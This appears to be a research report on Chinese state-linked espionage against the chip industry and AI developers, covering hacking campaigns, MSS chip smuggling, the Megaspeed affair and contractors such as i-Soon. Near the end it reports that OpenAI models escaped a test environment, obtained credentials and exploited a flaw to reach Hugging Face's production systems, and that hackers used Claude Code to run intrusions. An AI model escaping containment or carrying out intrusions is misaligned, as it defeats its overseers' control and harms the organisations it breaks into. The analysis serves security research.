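In 2023, Chinese hackers breached the email of the US commerce secretary, whose department writes the export rules. The breach is consistent with an interest in export policy, though her upcoming trip to China could also explain it.

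Export rules can also change suddenly. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. This reversed years of policy and came on the same day that the Justice Department announced a case against a smuggling operation in the United States (The Wire China, 2026). Such a decision may be worth more to Chinese AI developers than a stolen design, so people who can influence such decisions are attractive targets for spies.

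### Hackers inside chip companies

In 2020 the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft described the best-known campaign against the industry, by hackers it called Chimera. In 2018 and 2019 the hackers broke into at least seven chip companies around Hsinchu, the center of Taiwan's chip industry, in some cases by logging in to the remote-access system with stolen passwords. They then altered the memory of the server that checks employees' logins so that it would accept a password the hackers had chosen for any account. Employees' real passwords still worked, so the change was easy to miss.

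The hackers were looking for chip designs, source code and the software kits that chip companies provide to customers. CyCraft did not name the victims, and no public evidence shows whether a Chinese company ever used the files. CyCraft blamed China partly because the hackers' working hours and holidays matched the mainland's, and because a set of their notes was written in the simplified characters used there. These clues are better evidence than the choice of victim, but they don't show who gave the orders.

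Chimera also broke into NXP, a Dutch company that makes chips for cars, phones and bank cards. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that the hackers had been in NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020. They started with employees' account details from earlier leaks at sites such as LinkedIn and guessed passwords until some worked. To get past the second login check, they changed the phone numbers attached to the accounts. Every few weeks they looked for new material, encrypted it and sent it out through ordinary cloud-storage services.

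The stolen files included chip designs. NXP said the theft had caused no material damage and that its designs were too complex to copy easily. Designs are hard to turn into products, but NXP also had an incentive to reassure its customers and shareholders. Many of NXP's chips can be made without the most advanced factories, so Chinese manufacturers could have made better use of its designs than of Nvidia's.

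Investigators discovered the NXP intrusion because the same hackers had also broken into Transavia, a Dutch airline, and traffic from that intrusion led back to NXP. The group was probably collecting for more than one purpose, since airline records can show who traveled where but don't help in making chips.

Export controls did not create the hackers' interest in chips, which FireEye had already seen in 2012. Both campaigns ended before the 2022 controls, and the one at NXP began before the American sanctions on the Chinese telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019.

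Between March and June 2025, three groups sent malicious emails to Taiwan's chip industry. Proofpoint, an American email security firm, considered them aligned with China. One group used hacked Taiwanese university accounts to pose as graduate students looking for work, and wrote to companies that make, package and test chips. Another pretended to be an investment firm and approached analysts who followed the industry at large banks. The third sent fake security warnings to a chip company to collect passwords, and had tried the same company in November 2024.

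The hackers' approach to the bank analysts is the most revealing, because banks do not hold chip designs. Their analysts know who supplies whom, which factories are expanding and how companies expect export controls to affect them. The controls made this kind of information more valuable. Stock traders could also profit from it, so the hackers could have had a private motive. Proofpoint thought the activity probably reflected China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. It inferred this from Chinese policy, as CrowdStrike did with its conclusion about AI, and not from the hackers' own messages. Its evidence was emails and malware, which show what the hackers were after but not what they obtained.

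### The ministry's chip group

On November 21, 2026, The New York Times reported that the MSS had spent at least two years running a secret campaign to obtain advanced AI chips. Chen Yixin, who became minister of state security in late 2022, had set up a working group that reports directly to him. According to *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes the report, the group's job was to help Chinese companies acquire chips and smuggle them into the country, and to collect intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains.

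Unnamed serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe told the newspaper about the group. The ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions. Many outlets have repeated the story, including the Press Trust of India in Nagaland Post's *China’s spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026) and the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in *NYT*, but they all rely on the same report and so do not confirm it. The report is somewhat more credible because the officials came from several countries, though allied governments often share intelligence and the officials may have relied on the same information.

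Chen has said part of this in public. In April 2026 he wrote in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, that China should "deepen the struggle against blockades" and advance AI innovation, industry and applications. *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026) adds that Chen wanted to solve the problem of key technologies that China cannot get by asking, buying or begging. By writing this, an intelligence chief is telling his staff and the public that technology is part of the agency's work. But his article does not mention smuggling or a working group, and he could have used much the same words to urge Chinese researchers to invent what foreigners won't sell.

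The party has its own body for coordinating such efforts, the Central Science and Technology Commission, which Xi established in 2023. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership, heads it. Anadolu Ajansı reports that China has not published the commission's budget or plans. The commission could relay instructions that connect industrial policy to intelligence work, but no known document shows that it has done so.

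The timing suggests that the controls, more than the industrial plans, prompted the campaign. If the campaign began at least two years before the report, it was under way by late 2024, about two years after the controls took effect. The plans had called for Chinese-made chips since long before then. Smuggled foreign chips don't meet that goal, but they help meet demand until Chinese factories can replace them.

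### Smuggling for profit

American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases that could help test the report, but 范 (2026) notes in *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈* that none of the charging documents they have published names the MSS as a defendant or describes it as directing a sale. Prosecutors may leave out intelligence they want to protect, and a smuggler may not know who the final customer is. Even so, the claim that the ministry has a role in smuggling currently rests on what the unnamed officials told the newspaper.

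In one case, announced on March 19, 2026, New York prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company posed as the real buyer of servers containing Nvidia chips and ordered about $2.5 billion worth from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Middlemen allegedly repackaged servers, hid their labels and sent them on to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to get through the manufacturer's stock checks and American government inspections.

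High chip prices in China would draw people into this trade even if the MSS had no chip campaign. Fortune (2026) described another case in which a marketing executive from New York allegedly messaged a business partner in March 2024 about finding people to help move Nvidia chips to China. He called the business "lucrative" and mentioned millions in profits.

Procurement records show that Chinese state bodies are among the buyers. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies illicit networks, says that in 2024 it and The New York Times identified 12 state-affiliated organizations in China that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the 2022 controls. C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The sellers included the chips in much larger contracts, and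 most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry.

C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The New York indictment alleges shipments worth about 38 times as much in a few weeks, so either C4ADS could see only a small part of the trade or a few large operators account for most of it.

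The Chinese military also wants these chips. Tom's Hardware reported that about 500 of 3,800 Chinese procurement records on high-end chips and computing from 2019 to 2025 showed military units looking for Nvidia hardware, including units that work on nuclear simulations, war games and cyberattacks. Some of the requests came before the controls, when the chips were much easier to buy, and a request does not prove that the chips arrived. Still, an intelligence service would have good reason to help these units get them.

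### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

The most prominent allegations of MSS involvement concern Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that began buying Nvidia chips in 2024. TechSpot's *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang* says that the company has been building data centers in Southeast Asia and renting their computing power to the Chinese company Alibaba. Renting lets a Chinese company use restricted chips without importing them. American officials also suspect that Megaspeed sent chips on to China.

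Suspicions about Megaspeed predate the spying allegations. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing "suspicious activity", according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Huang, who was still its chief executive, and the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. In October 2025, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary to complain about American chips reaching China through Megaspeed and a network of shell companies. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with the export controls, and that Huang left in August 2025.

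In February 2025, Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases. Its government has stressed that the inquiry is not about espionage. In a separate case, Singaporean prosecutors have charged several people with fraud over servers that went to Malaysia and then to an unknown destination. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that one of the accused was deeply involved in Megaspeed, although the charges do not name the company.

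In November 2026, an allegation became public that the MSS had recruited Huang to learn about American AI chips, and possibly to influence Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with whom she had a close relationship. (They are not related.) Jensen Huang had spent years urging the American government to allow more chip sales to China. The allegation comes from a classified memo that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, sent to senior officials earlier that year, and from unnamed officials who described the memo to reporters. The government has not released it. Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang in November, and he returned as chief executive after President Trump said he was not a security threat and pushed for his reinstatement.

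American agencies agree that their intelligence shows Alice Huang was in contact with people associated with the MSS, but they disagree on what this means, according to AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on five unnamed people. Rubio's memo indicated that the ministry had recruited her. The FBI, which handles counterintelligence cases, believes the intelligence does not show that she was an officer or asset of a Chinese service. The CIA thinks it does not clearly show that she held sensitive national security information or passed any to China, but acknowledges that new evidence may appear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was unclear whether she was an asset.

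The CIA also says the contact may have an innocent explanation, since Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services. Meetings with the MSS are therefore weak evidence that it had recruited her. But the ministry could have learned a good deal about Nvidia from them without recruiting anyone. 陳 quotes Alex Joske, an Australian researcher who studies the ministry, as saying that it sometimes does not tell people they are working for it. If so, whether she was a spy may have no clear answer, even for someone who knows all the facts.

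China has called the spying allegations "pure fabrication", and reporters have been unable to reach Huang. Nvidia says it does not share classified information with customers and that customers do not ask it to lobby Washington over chip policy toward China. Its spokesman also pointed out that Beijing has promoted Chinese alternatives and strictly limited imports of Nvidia's data-center products. Those policies are some evidence against a campaign to influence Nvidia's sales policy, although a government can discourage its companies from depending on Nvidia and still want some of its best chips.

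Research on the links between Megaspeed's backers and the Chinese state is also inconclusive. Strider Technologies, an American intelligence firm, calculated that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government money had gone through companies tied to Huang's family or business associates. The Hitavada reported that some of it paid for data centers that received Nvidia chips. The New York Times, which reported the analysis, described the companies' ties to military contractors as mostly indirect and found no proof that the armed forces had used the data centers. Chinese governments at all levels heavily subsidize technology companies, so a subsidy does not show that a company works for the intelligence services.

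By early December 2026, prosecutors had announced no charges against Alice Huang, Megaspeed or anyone at Nvidia. The FBI is looking into the reports about her, but the Justice Department has not concluded that she was a Chinese spy, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Justice Department hasn't concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*. CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* describes this inquiry as separate from the export inquiry. Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche said prosecutors have no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia.

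The possible offenses are failing to register as the agent of a foreign interest and acting as an agent of a foreign government. Prosecutors can prove either without showing that anyone stole a secret, so even a conviction might not establish that chip technology reached China. The export inquiry could end without resolving whether there was spying. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* notes that most public information about how officials handled that case comes from unnamed sources, and that Singapore complained of receiving little American help with its own case.

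### Orders, hackers and middlemen

If the report about Chen's working group is accurate, it is the most direct evidence so far that Chinese leaders assign technology targets to their intelligence service. It describes a named minister, a specific product and a team with a defined job, whereas the industrial plans only list sectors. The evidence for it is weaker than in the Jiangsu case, where prosecutors could quote messages from the intelligence officers. The public evidence from Chimera, NXP and the 2025 phishing includes no instruction from a state body, but the hackers returned to NXP every few weeks for more than two years, so they clearly had a lasting interest in its work.

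The tasks described in the report also don't fit the shopping-list theory, because Chen's group allegedly helps companies get a finished product rather than the means to make one. The group's work would matter less if Washington lifted the controls and more if it tightened them, even if the industrial plans stayed the same.

The method seems to depend on what China wants. Hackers took chip designs from NXP and targeted bank analysts for their market knowledge. Employees can take designs too. Micron employees allegedly took memory technology, and a Google engineer took AI chip secrets. Restricted chips, however, have to be shipped to China or used remotely by Chinese companies in foreign data centers. Shipping them requires buyers, shipping agents and false paperwork, and officials told The New York Times that the MSS is comfortable using businesses as cover.

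Human sources may also be better than hackers at influencing export policy, since hackers who read an executive's email can't easily change the executive's mind. Peter Mattis, a former CIA analyst who leads the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the MSS wants to influence decisions about technology as well as learn technical specifications. If he is right, counts of intrusions will leave out much of what the ministry now does about chips.

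## Who chooses the targets

If The New York Times's sources are right about the chip working group, China's minister of state security personally set up one collection effort. For most Chinese hacking, outsiders have no comparable information about the role of senior officials, though they know much more about the hackers and the local officers who pay them. The theory that China's plans guide its hackers needs evidence about both groups, because somebody has to turn a goal such as better ships or new drugs into a decision to break into a particular company.

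### From a plan to an intrusion

According to the theory, party and state planners set a goal. A research institute or state-owned company that lacks the technology to meet it asks for help, and the MSS passes the request to one of its provincial branches. Officers there give the job to a front company or contractor. *China's Hacking Ecosystem*, by the American security firm SentinelOne, presents a version of this theory in which users of technology may turn to the PLA's hacking units or the MSS, and all this activity produces a constant flow of scientific, technical and industrial targets.

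The evidence comes mainly from an American indictment of MSS officers in Hainan, files leaked in 2024 from a contractor called i-Soon, and charges that prosecutors made public in March 2025. It covers some parts of the targeting process much better than others.

| Link | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Planners to the MSS | Chen Yixin's article; unnamed officials' account of the chip group | Mostly inferred |
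| Institutes and state companies to MSS officers | Aviation experts told a Jiangsu officer what they wanted; a Hainan officer kept in touch with submarine designers | Trial evidence in Jiangsu; in Hainan, prosecutors allege contact but describe no requests |
| MSS headquarters to provincial branches | Malware for Hainan in 2012; an award for a Hainan officer | Alleged for tools and rewards, inferred for targets |
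| Provincial officers to front companies | Hiring, payroll and training in Hainan | Alleged in detail |
| Police and MSS bureaus to contractors | Leaked contracts and chats; requests to hack particular critics | Documented in the leak, alleged in the charges |
| Contractors to police and MSS bureaus | Samples and stolen email offered for sale | Documented in the leak, alleged in the charges |

Higher up the chain, investigators can trace tools more easily than orders. In one leaked chat, i-Soon staff discuss software flaws that hackers find at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. They believed that "the Ministry" gave the flaws to Jiangsu every year but not to every province, according to *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* by HarfangLab, a French security firm. HarfangLab takes "the Ministry" to mean the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police.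 Lawfare reported that the staff thought provincial security agencies then passed such flaws to contractors. Even if the ministry did supply the flaws, it could have left the choice of targets to the provinces.

### The Hainan branch

In May 2021 a grand jury in San Diego charged three officers of the MSS's Hainan branch and one hacker, and prosecutors released the charges in July. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Ding Xiaoyang* (2021) describes in unusual detail how a branch runs its hackers. Prosecutors allege that the branch set up its first front company, Hainan Kehua, in July 2009, and Hainan Xiandun, the company behind APT40, in June 2011. On three consecutive days that June, the officer Ding Xiaoyang registered web domains for controlling malware.

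A university in Hainan allegedly helped run Xiandun. The company gave the university library's address as its own, and a computer science professor helped with payroll, benefits and recruitment. The officers secretly sponsored hacking contests at the university in 2013 and 2016 to find recruits, and hired linguists from its language school to translate stolen research. They also oversaw the hackers' training, vacations and performance awards. If this is accurate, Xiandun was an MSS office with a company's name, and its hackers probably had little freedom to choose their targets. It is much less clear who, if anyone, chose targets for the officers.

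The stolen material would have suited several kinds of user. The last column of the table combines prosecutors' statements with inference.

| Date | What the hackers took or sought | Likely users |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2012 | Research on Ebola treatments and vaccines | Drug companies, health or biodefense officials |
| August–November 2016 | About 900 files of chemical formulas from a Swiss company whose products include maritime paints | Chemical companies, shipbuilders |
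| June 2017 | A California university's research on underwater sound | The navy |
| November 2017 | A defense contractor's data on US Navy submarines and the missiles they launch | The navy, submarine designers |
| December 2017 | Data from a Malaysian rail company and a political party | A Chinese state-owned company bidding for a railway contract |
| January 2018 | A Cambodian ministry's files on talks about the Mekong River | Diplomats |

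Made in China 2025 covers ships, rail equipment and biopharmaceuticals, so several of these thefts match the plan by sector. But the rail theft concerned a multibillion-dollar bid, not the design of trains, and looks more like the PLA's earlier thefts for state-owned companies. The Cambodian theft was political. The hackers copied files about the Mekong on the day China discussed the river with Cambodia and other countries.

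Ten of the 22 victims that prosecutors list did maritime research or made products for ships. Shipbuilding is one of the plan's sectors, but Hainan is an island in the South China Sea with a major naval base, so the local branch had other reasons to collect maritime intelligence. From 2012 to 2017, Ding kept in touch with institutes that design conventional and nuclear submarines. Those contacts are the closest evidence in the case of a customer with a technical need. Prosecutors do not say what the institutes asked for, or whether they received any of the stolen data.

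The Ebola research is also hard to classify. The hackers prepared malware for it in September 2012, more than a year before the large West African epidemic began. Prosecutors say Chinese drug companies would have benefited from the research. However, one of the officers had been collecting public documents about an American biosecurity program since 2010, and the hackers later searched the National Institutes of Health's network for its biodefense research office. These searches suggest an interest in biological defense at least as much as an effort to help an industry.

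The Hainan branch seems to have served many customers instead of carrying out one plan. The indictment cites no industrial plan and quotes no written order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* similarly describes APT31, another group that worked for the MSS, as supporting economic espionage, foreign intelligence and the repression of critics abroad.

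### What i-Soon sold

Unlike Xiandun, i-Soon had to find customers. The company started in Shanghai in 2010 and based its hacking teams in Chengdu. On February 16, 2024, someone anonymously posted more than 570 of its files on GitHub, a code-sharing website. HarfangLab found no sign of tampering but warned that the sales documents may not be entirely truthful. The Chinese government said it had no links to the activities described in the files.

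*The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series of reports by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, describes contract books that divide i-Soon's customers into police, state security, the military and other companies. The police were the main customers, according to SentinelOne analyst Dakota Cary, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In *United States of America v. Wu Haibo*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 police or state security bureaus in 31 provinces and municipalities. These bureaus sometimes acted independently, so if one rejected an offer, i-Soon could try the others.

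I-Soon allegedly charged the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analyzing the contents. Hotham and Teng (2024) reported a fee of $55,000 for hacking a Vietnamese government ministry. The company also sold software that customers could use to do their own hacking. The BfV counted 22 products, priced from 30,000 to 800,000 yuan, including tools for breaking into email accounts, hiding an operator's location and sorting stolen messages. In 2021 the company earned tens of millions of dollars, and its managers expected about $75 million a year by 2025.

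i-Soon's products suggest that its customers had more stolen data than they could read. Several of its main programs sort documents, search emails or map who writes to whom, and HarfangLab concluded that the company had more trouble processing data than breaking into networks. A bureau with a backlog of unread email has little reason to order more at random, but a contractor may still profit from finding something the bureau has overlooked.

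### Hacking first, selling later

Prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officers, and allege that the company worked sometimes on request and sometimes on its own initiative. In December 2016, a Chengdu police officer told i-Soon to attack the website of a New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party, and the company's hackers briefly shut the site down. In July 2022, i-Soon hackers broke into at least one email account at the New York State Assembly, and prosecutors mention no request for that break-in. The hackers then offered the stolen emails to several MSS branches, advertising a message to the legislature from members of a religious group banned in China.

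The BfV found that i-Soon routinely sent customers a sample of the stolen data. i-Soon delivered the full set if the customer approved and otherwise went after other data. The sample from one Kazakh telecommunications company was 820 gigabytes. HarfangLab also saw hints in the chats that i-Soon kept access to some networks, hoping to find a buyer later.

A theft that no agency had requested could lead to an order. i-Soon gained access to about 200 email addresses at an American religious organization with millions of members and offered the inboxes to the police and the MSS. Prosecutors say that at least one agency expressed further interest and gave i-Soon direction. i-Soon could also supply the same stolen material to more than one customer. In February 2017, police ordered it to break into a Hong Kong newspaper executive's account, and by May it had also given data from the account to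 the MSS. An analyst who learned only about the later sale could easily mistake an ordered theft for a speculative one.

The other two of the twelve people charged were Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai (Tucker and Kang, 2025, *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Yin Kecheng*, Yin broke into networks and Zhou sold the data or the access. Their alleged victims included defense contractors, a law firm, a county government and a hospital system. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025) reports that Yin told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military" and hoped to earn enough to buy a car. Zhou had once worked in i-Soon's consulting division, and at least once sold Yin's stolen data with the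 help of an i-Soon employee.

Speculative hacking can be cheap. Prosecutors list bitcoin payments totaling about $466 for servers the group rented between June and October 2019. Labor costs more, but the margins can still be large. In a hypothetical case where each break-in costs a contractor $1,000 and a bureau pays $10,000 for an inbox it wants, the contractor breaks even by selling one inbox in ten. It can therefore afford many wrong guesses, whose victims may have nothing that any official wanted.

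### i-Soon's targets and the plans

Few of i-Soon's known targets worked on the technologies in China's plans. In the operations list the BfV analyzed, about 44 percent of targets were government bodies and 24 percent were telecommunications companies. The rest were medical, scientific or educational institutions, and science and technology made up at most 14 percent. i-Soon offered call records from the telecommunications companies, not equipment designs, so these targets, like Salt Typhoon's, are not a sign of technology theft.

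HarfangLab compiled a longer list, which includes some organizations that i-Soon may only have considered hacking. It has ministries, armed forces, airlines, hospitals and universities, along with Thailand's space technology agency, Turkey's scientific research council and an applied mechanics institute in Taiwan. It has no chipmaker, aircraft manufacturer, drug company or AI developer. The closest case to technology theft in the American charges is the hacking of a state research university, where i-Soon took data in early 2020 and broke into a web server of the health sciences center. Prosecutors do not say who wanted the data.

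This is strong evidence that much Chinese contract hacking serves political aims, but i-Soon is a poor guide to what the MSS's technical officers want. Police forces mostly want information on dissidents, minorities and criminals, so a contractor that depends on them will mostly collect that. The leak also comes from one medium-sized company. HarfangLab mentions a list of countries where i-Soon planned to gain access in 2022, before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT. The absence of AI developers from the leak is therefore weak evidence about demand for their secrets since then.

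### How orders and guesses can look alike

Knowing which industries were hacked is not enough to determine who chose the targets. In November 2017, hackers working under MSS officers in Hainan allegedly took submarine data from an American defense contractor. In 2020, Yin allegedly searched a foreign conglomerate's files for folders with names such as "Warship Design Centers", and Zhou allegedly sold the data or access to it. A count by sector would put both cases in the same category, even though the MSS allegedly supervised the first and the hackers in the second were allegedly working for private profit.

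If officials direct collection, the victims match China's needs because officials tell the hackers what China needs. In a market, contractors can arrive at the same victims by watching what sells. If a bureau buys naval research but rejects price lists, its suppliers learn to look for naval research. Contractors can also choose targets based on the published plans, as Shedd's account suggests, so a new plan could lead to a wave of intrusions that no official ordered.

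Contractors who choose their own targets should hack more organizations of no use to the state, because they sometimes guess wrong about what it wants. But a useless victim doesn't show who chose the target, since hackers under orders also break into irrelevant organizations to reach their real targets. The Hainan group used a German conglomerate's email accounts to send malicious messages to a defense contractor. Duplicated work is equally ambiguous evidence. i-Soon's files describe Britain's foreign ministry as already taken by another contractor, which could mean that an agency had divided up the targets or that a competitor got there first.

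The two explanations overlap. In Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024), Cary described the leak as evidence that government requirements drive competition among contractors. Officials choose a subject, and contractors choose the victims. That arrangement fits i-Soon well, but Hainan seems to have worked much more like an office under direct control. The freelancers Li and Dong, who allegedly stole for themselves with help from MSS officers, fall in between.

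Even the hackers may not know who chose their targets. Margin Research's *Same Same, but Different* (2024) explains that some companies bid for government contracts, while others work for larger contractors or join with small firms. A hacker at the end of such an arrangement may know which company is paying but not which agency wants the data.

### The records that would decide

The most useful record would be a dated list of collection requirements that MSS headquarters sent to a provincial branch. Investigators could compare it with the industrial plans and the branch's later intrusions. If the list repeated goals from a new plan and the branch's hackers then moved into those fields, that would be strong evidence of central direction. Requests from institutes such as the submarine designers would show whether the demand came from engineers instead, as it partly did in Jiangsu.

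To tell whether a contractor or its client chose a target, investigators would need to know whether the request or the break-in came first. i-Soon's contract books give the end user, the price, the completion date and a summary of the work. Investigators would also need the date of the original request, to compare with server logs from the first break-in. Even a contractor that broke in first might have been responding to demand if it had recently sold similar data to the same bureau.

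Knowing which offers MSS bureaus rejected would be nearly as useful as knowing what they bought. If they turned down chip designs but bought diplomatic email, that would weaken the view that the plans determine what they collect, even if contractors had stolen plenty of chip designs. Knowing the reasons for promotions and awards would also help. In May 2018, the MSS gave Ding an award for young leaders while he was overseeing Xiandun's hackers. An award for submarine data would suggest different priorities from an award for the files on the Mekong.

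## Intrusions against AI developers

i-Soon did much of its known work before the AI boom. Since then, only one attempt to break into a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable models, has been publicly linked to hackers thought to be Chinese. It happened in 2024 and apparently failed. A larger Chinese campaign in 2025 hit technology companies whose names are still secret. Several incidents in 2026 affected AI companies or their suppliers, but the public evidence does not connect them to the Chinese state.

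### The emails to OpenAI's staff

In May 2024, someone using a free email account wrote to fewer than ten people in the United States, complaining of trouble with an AI tool and asking for help from "technical personnel". The attachment, "some problems.zip", was designed to show a document full of error messages while installing SugarGh0st, a program that records keystrokes and lets a remote operator take screenshots and copy files. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* connected all the recipients to one leading American AI organization but did not name it, as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* noted.

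OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), published in October, describes a tip the company received in May from a "credible source", whose security team had seen malicious emails sent to the work and personal accounts of some OpenAI employees. The attachment has the same name as the one Proofpoint reported, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint for a picture of the email. The two companies were almost certainly describing the same campaign, so it should not be counted twice.

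OpenAI said its security systems blocked the emails before they reached employees' work inboxes. It described the attempts as unsuccessful but did not say what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts, which a company's filters do not protect. There is no published evidence that any employee opened the file.

The evidence that the hackers were Chinese is modest. Researchers at Cisco, who first described SugarGh0st in November 2023, thought its operators worked in Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of language in earlier campaigns but no stronger evidence. SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0st RAT, an old and widely available program that Chinese-speaking hackers often use. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary", but neither OpenAI nor Proofpoint named a Chinese agency. The emails could have come from an MSS contractor or from hackers who hoped to find a buyer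 later.

Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, since they chose AI experts and asked for technical staff. It also cited a Reuters report that American officials were working on new limits to China's access to such technology, but that report is unlikely to have prompted the emails, because it came out on May 8, 2024, the same day Proofpoint first saw the malicious file. Hackers already had a motive, because the United States had restricted sales of AI chips to China a year and a half earlier.

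The group did not specialize in AI, and OpenAI may have been one of many varied targets. The group's few known earlier campaigns with SugarGh0st had targeted an American telecommunications company, an international media organization and a South Asian government body. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. Their users had asked for ways to attack a well-known carmaker, subjects that would interest government employees, and new versions of a job recruitment message.

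### The thirty targets of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations. The case became famous because the AI carried out most of the operation. It is less relevant to spying on AI companies, because the hackers misused Anthropic's product and the company did not report an intrusion into its own network.

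Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and "a handful" of confirmed break-ins. The hackers themselves chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. This mix would fit an intelligence service with many customers, as in Hainan, at least as well as a campaign guided by an industrial plan.

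The hackers told Claude to search one technology company's databases and pick out proprietary information. Anthropic did not say what the company makes or what the hackers found there. The unnamed victims could include an AI developer, since large technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta build AI, but the description fits many other firms equally well. Anthropic's example of a database theft involved account details and scrambled passwords, which are mainly useful for getting further into a network. There were also signs that the hackers passed their access to other teams, whose aims may have differed.

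Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) described this as a high-confidence attribution. The company could observe the hackers unusually well because it could read their instructions to the AI. However, its report includes no server addresses or other technical traces that outsiders could check, and it does not explain why the company concluded the group worked for the state. China's foreign ministry said the accusation lacked evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

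### Suppliers and cloud accounts in 2026

AI developers rely on outside companies for training data, software and computing power, and those companies may be easier to hack. In 2026 hackers stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and put it up for auction. CAIS, an American AI safety nonprofit, described the theft as part of a wave of attacks on the software that AI companies use. Google tied one of the largest attacks in that wave to North Korea. The auction suggests that the thieves wanted money, although an intelligence service could have been among the bidders.

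Unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, through another supplier's systems. A letter published by Rep. Latta's office mentions these reports and says the incident was "not model-weight theft". The intruders could query Mythos while their access lasted, but they did not get a copy of the model. The letter warns that China will "almost certainly" try to obtain such systems, but it does not attribute this incident to China.

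In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. It was the best-documented break-in at an AI company that year, and China was not involved. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained login credentials and found a previously unknown software flaw. Skilled state hackers use the same methods, so an investigator who knew only the victim and the methods could easily have blamed state hackers for the break-in.

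Hackers also break into cloud accounts for computing power, and those who do may not care what the account's owner makes. In September, Google reported that hackers linked to China were running AI inside cloud accounts they had broken into, which gave them the victims' computing power and helped them avoid some outside monitoring (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). CrowdStrike found that intrusions into cloud systems by state-linked groups of all countries rose 266 percent in 2025, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). That figure covers every industry, but the trend matters to AI developers because they keep much of their work in the cloud.

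CrowdStrike also reported that Chinese groups had kept long-term access to technology organizations in North America, according to The Washington Times (2026). The article names no AI developers among those organizations. CrowdStrike believes the hackers are after AI, but this is an inference. In another recent case, suspected Chinese hackers posed as an Anthropic employee, rather than breaking into the company, to steal the passwords of AI policy experts (Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*).

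### What an intruder could take

Model weights are the most valuable files an AI developer has. A thief could run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not cut off access by closing an account. But weights are the end result of training, so someone who wants to build the next model would learn more from the training code and from records of which experiments worked.

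| What intruders might want | What they could do with it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without the developer's knowledge | No publicly confirmed theft |
| Training code | Reproduce the developer's methods | No known theft by Chinese state hackers |
| Training data | Train a competing model | Hackers stole data from Mercor; no public link to China |
| Research notes and internal messages | Avoid failed experiments, learn the developer's plans | A hacker took some from OpenAI in 2023; no known link to China |
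| Customers' conversations and accounts | Spy on customers or enter their networks | No known theft from an AI developer by Chinese state hackers |
| Use of a restricted model | Get its help until someone notices | Unknown users reached Mythos; no public link to China |

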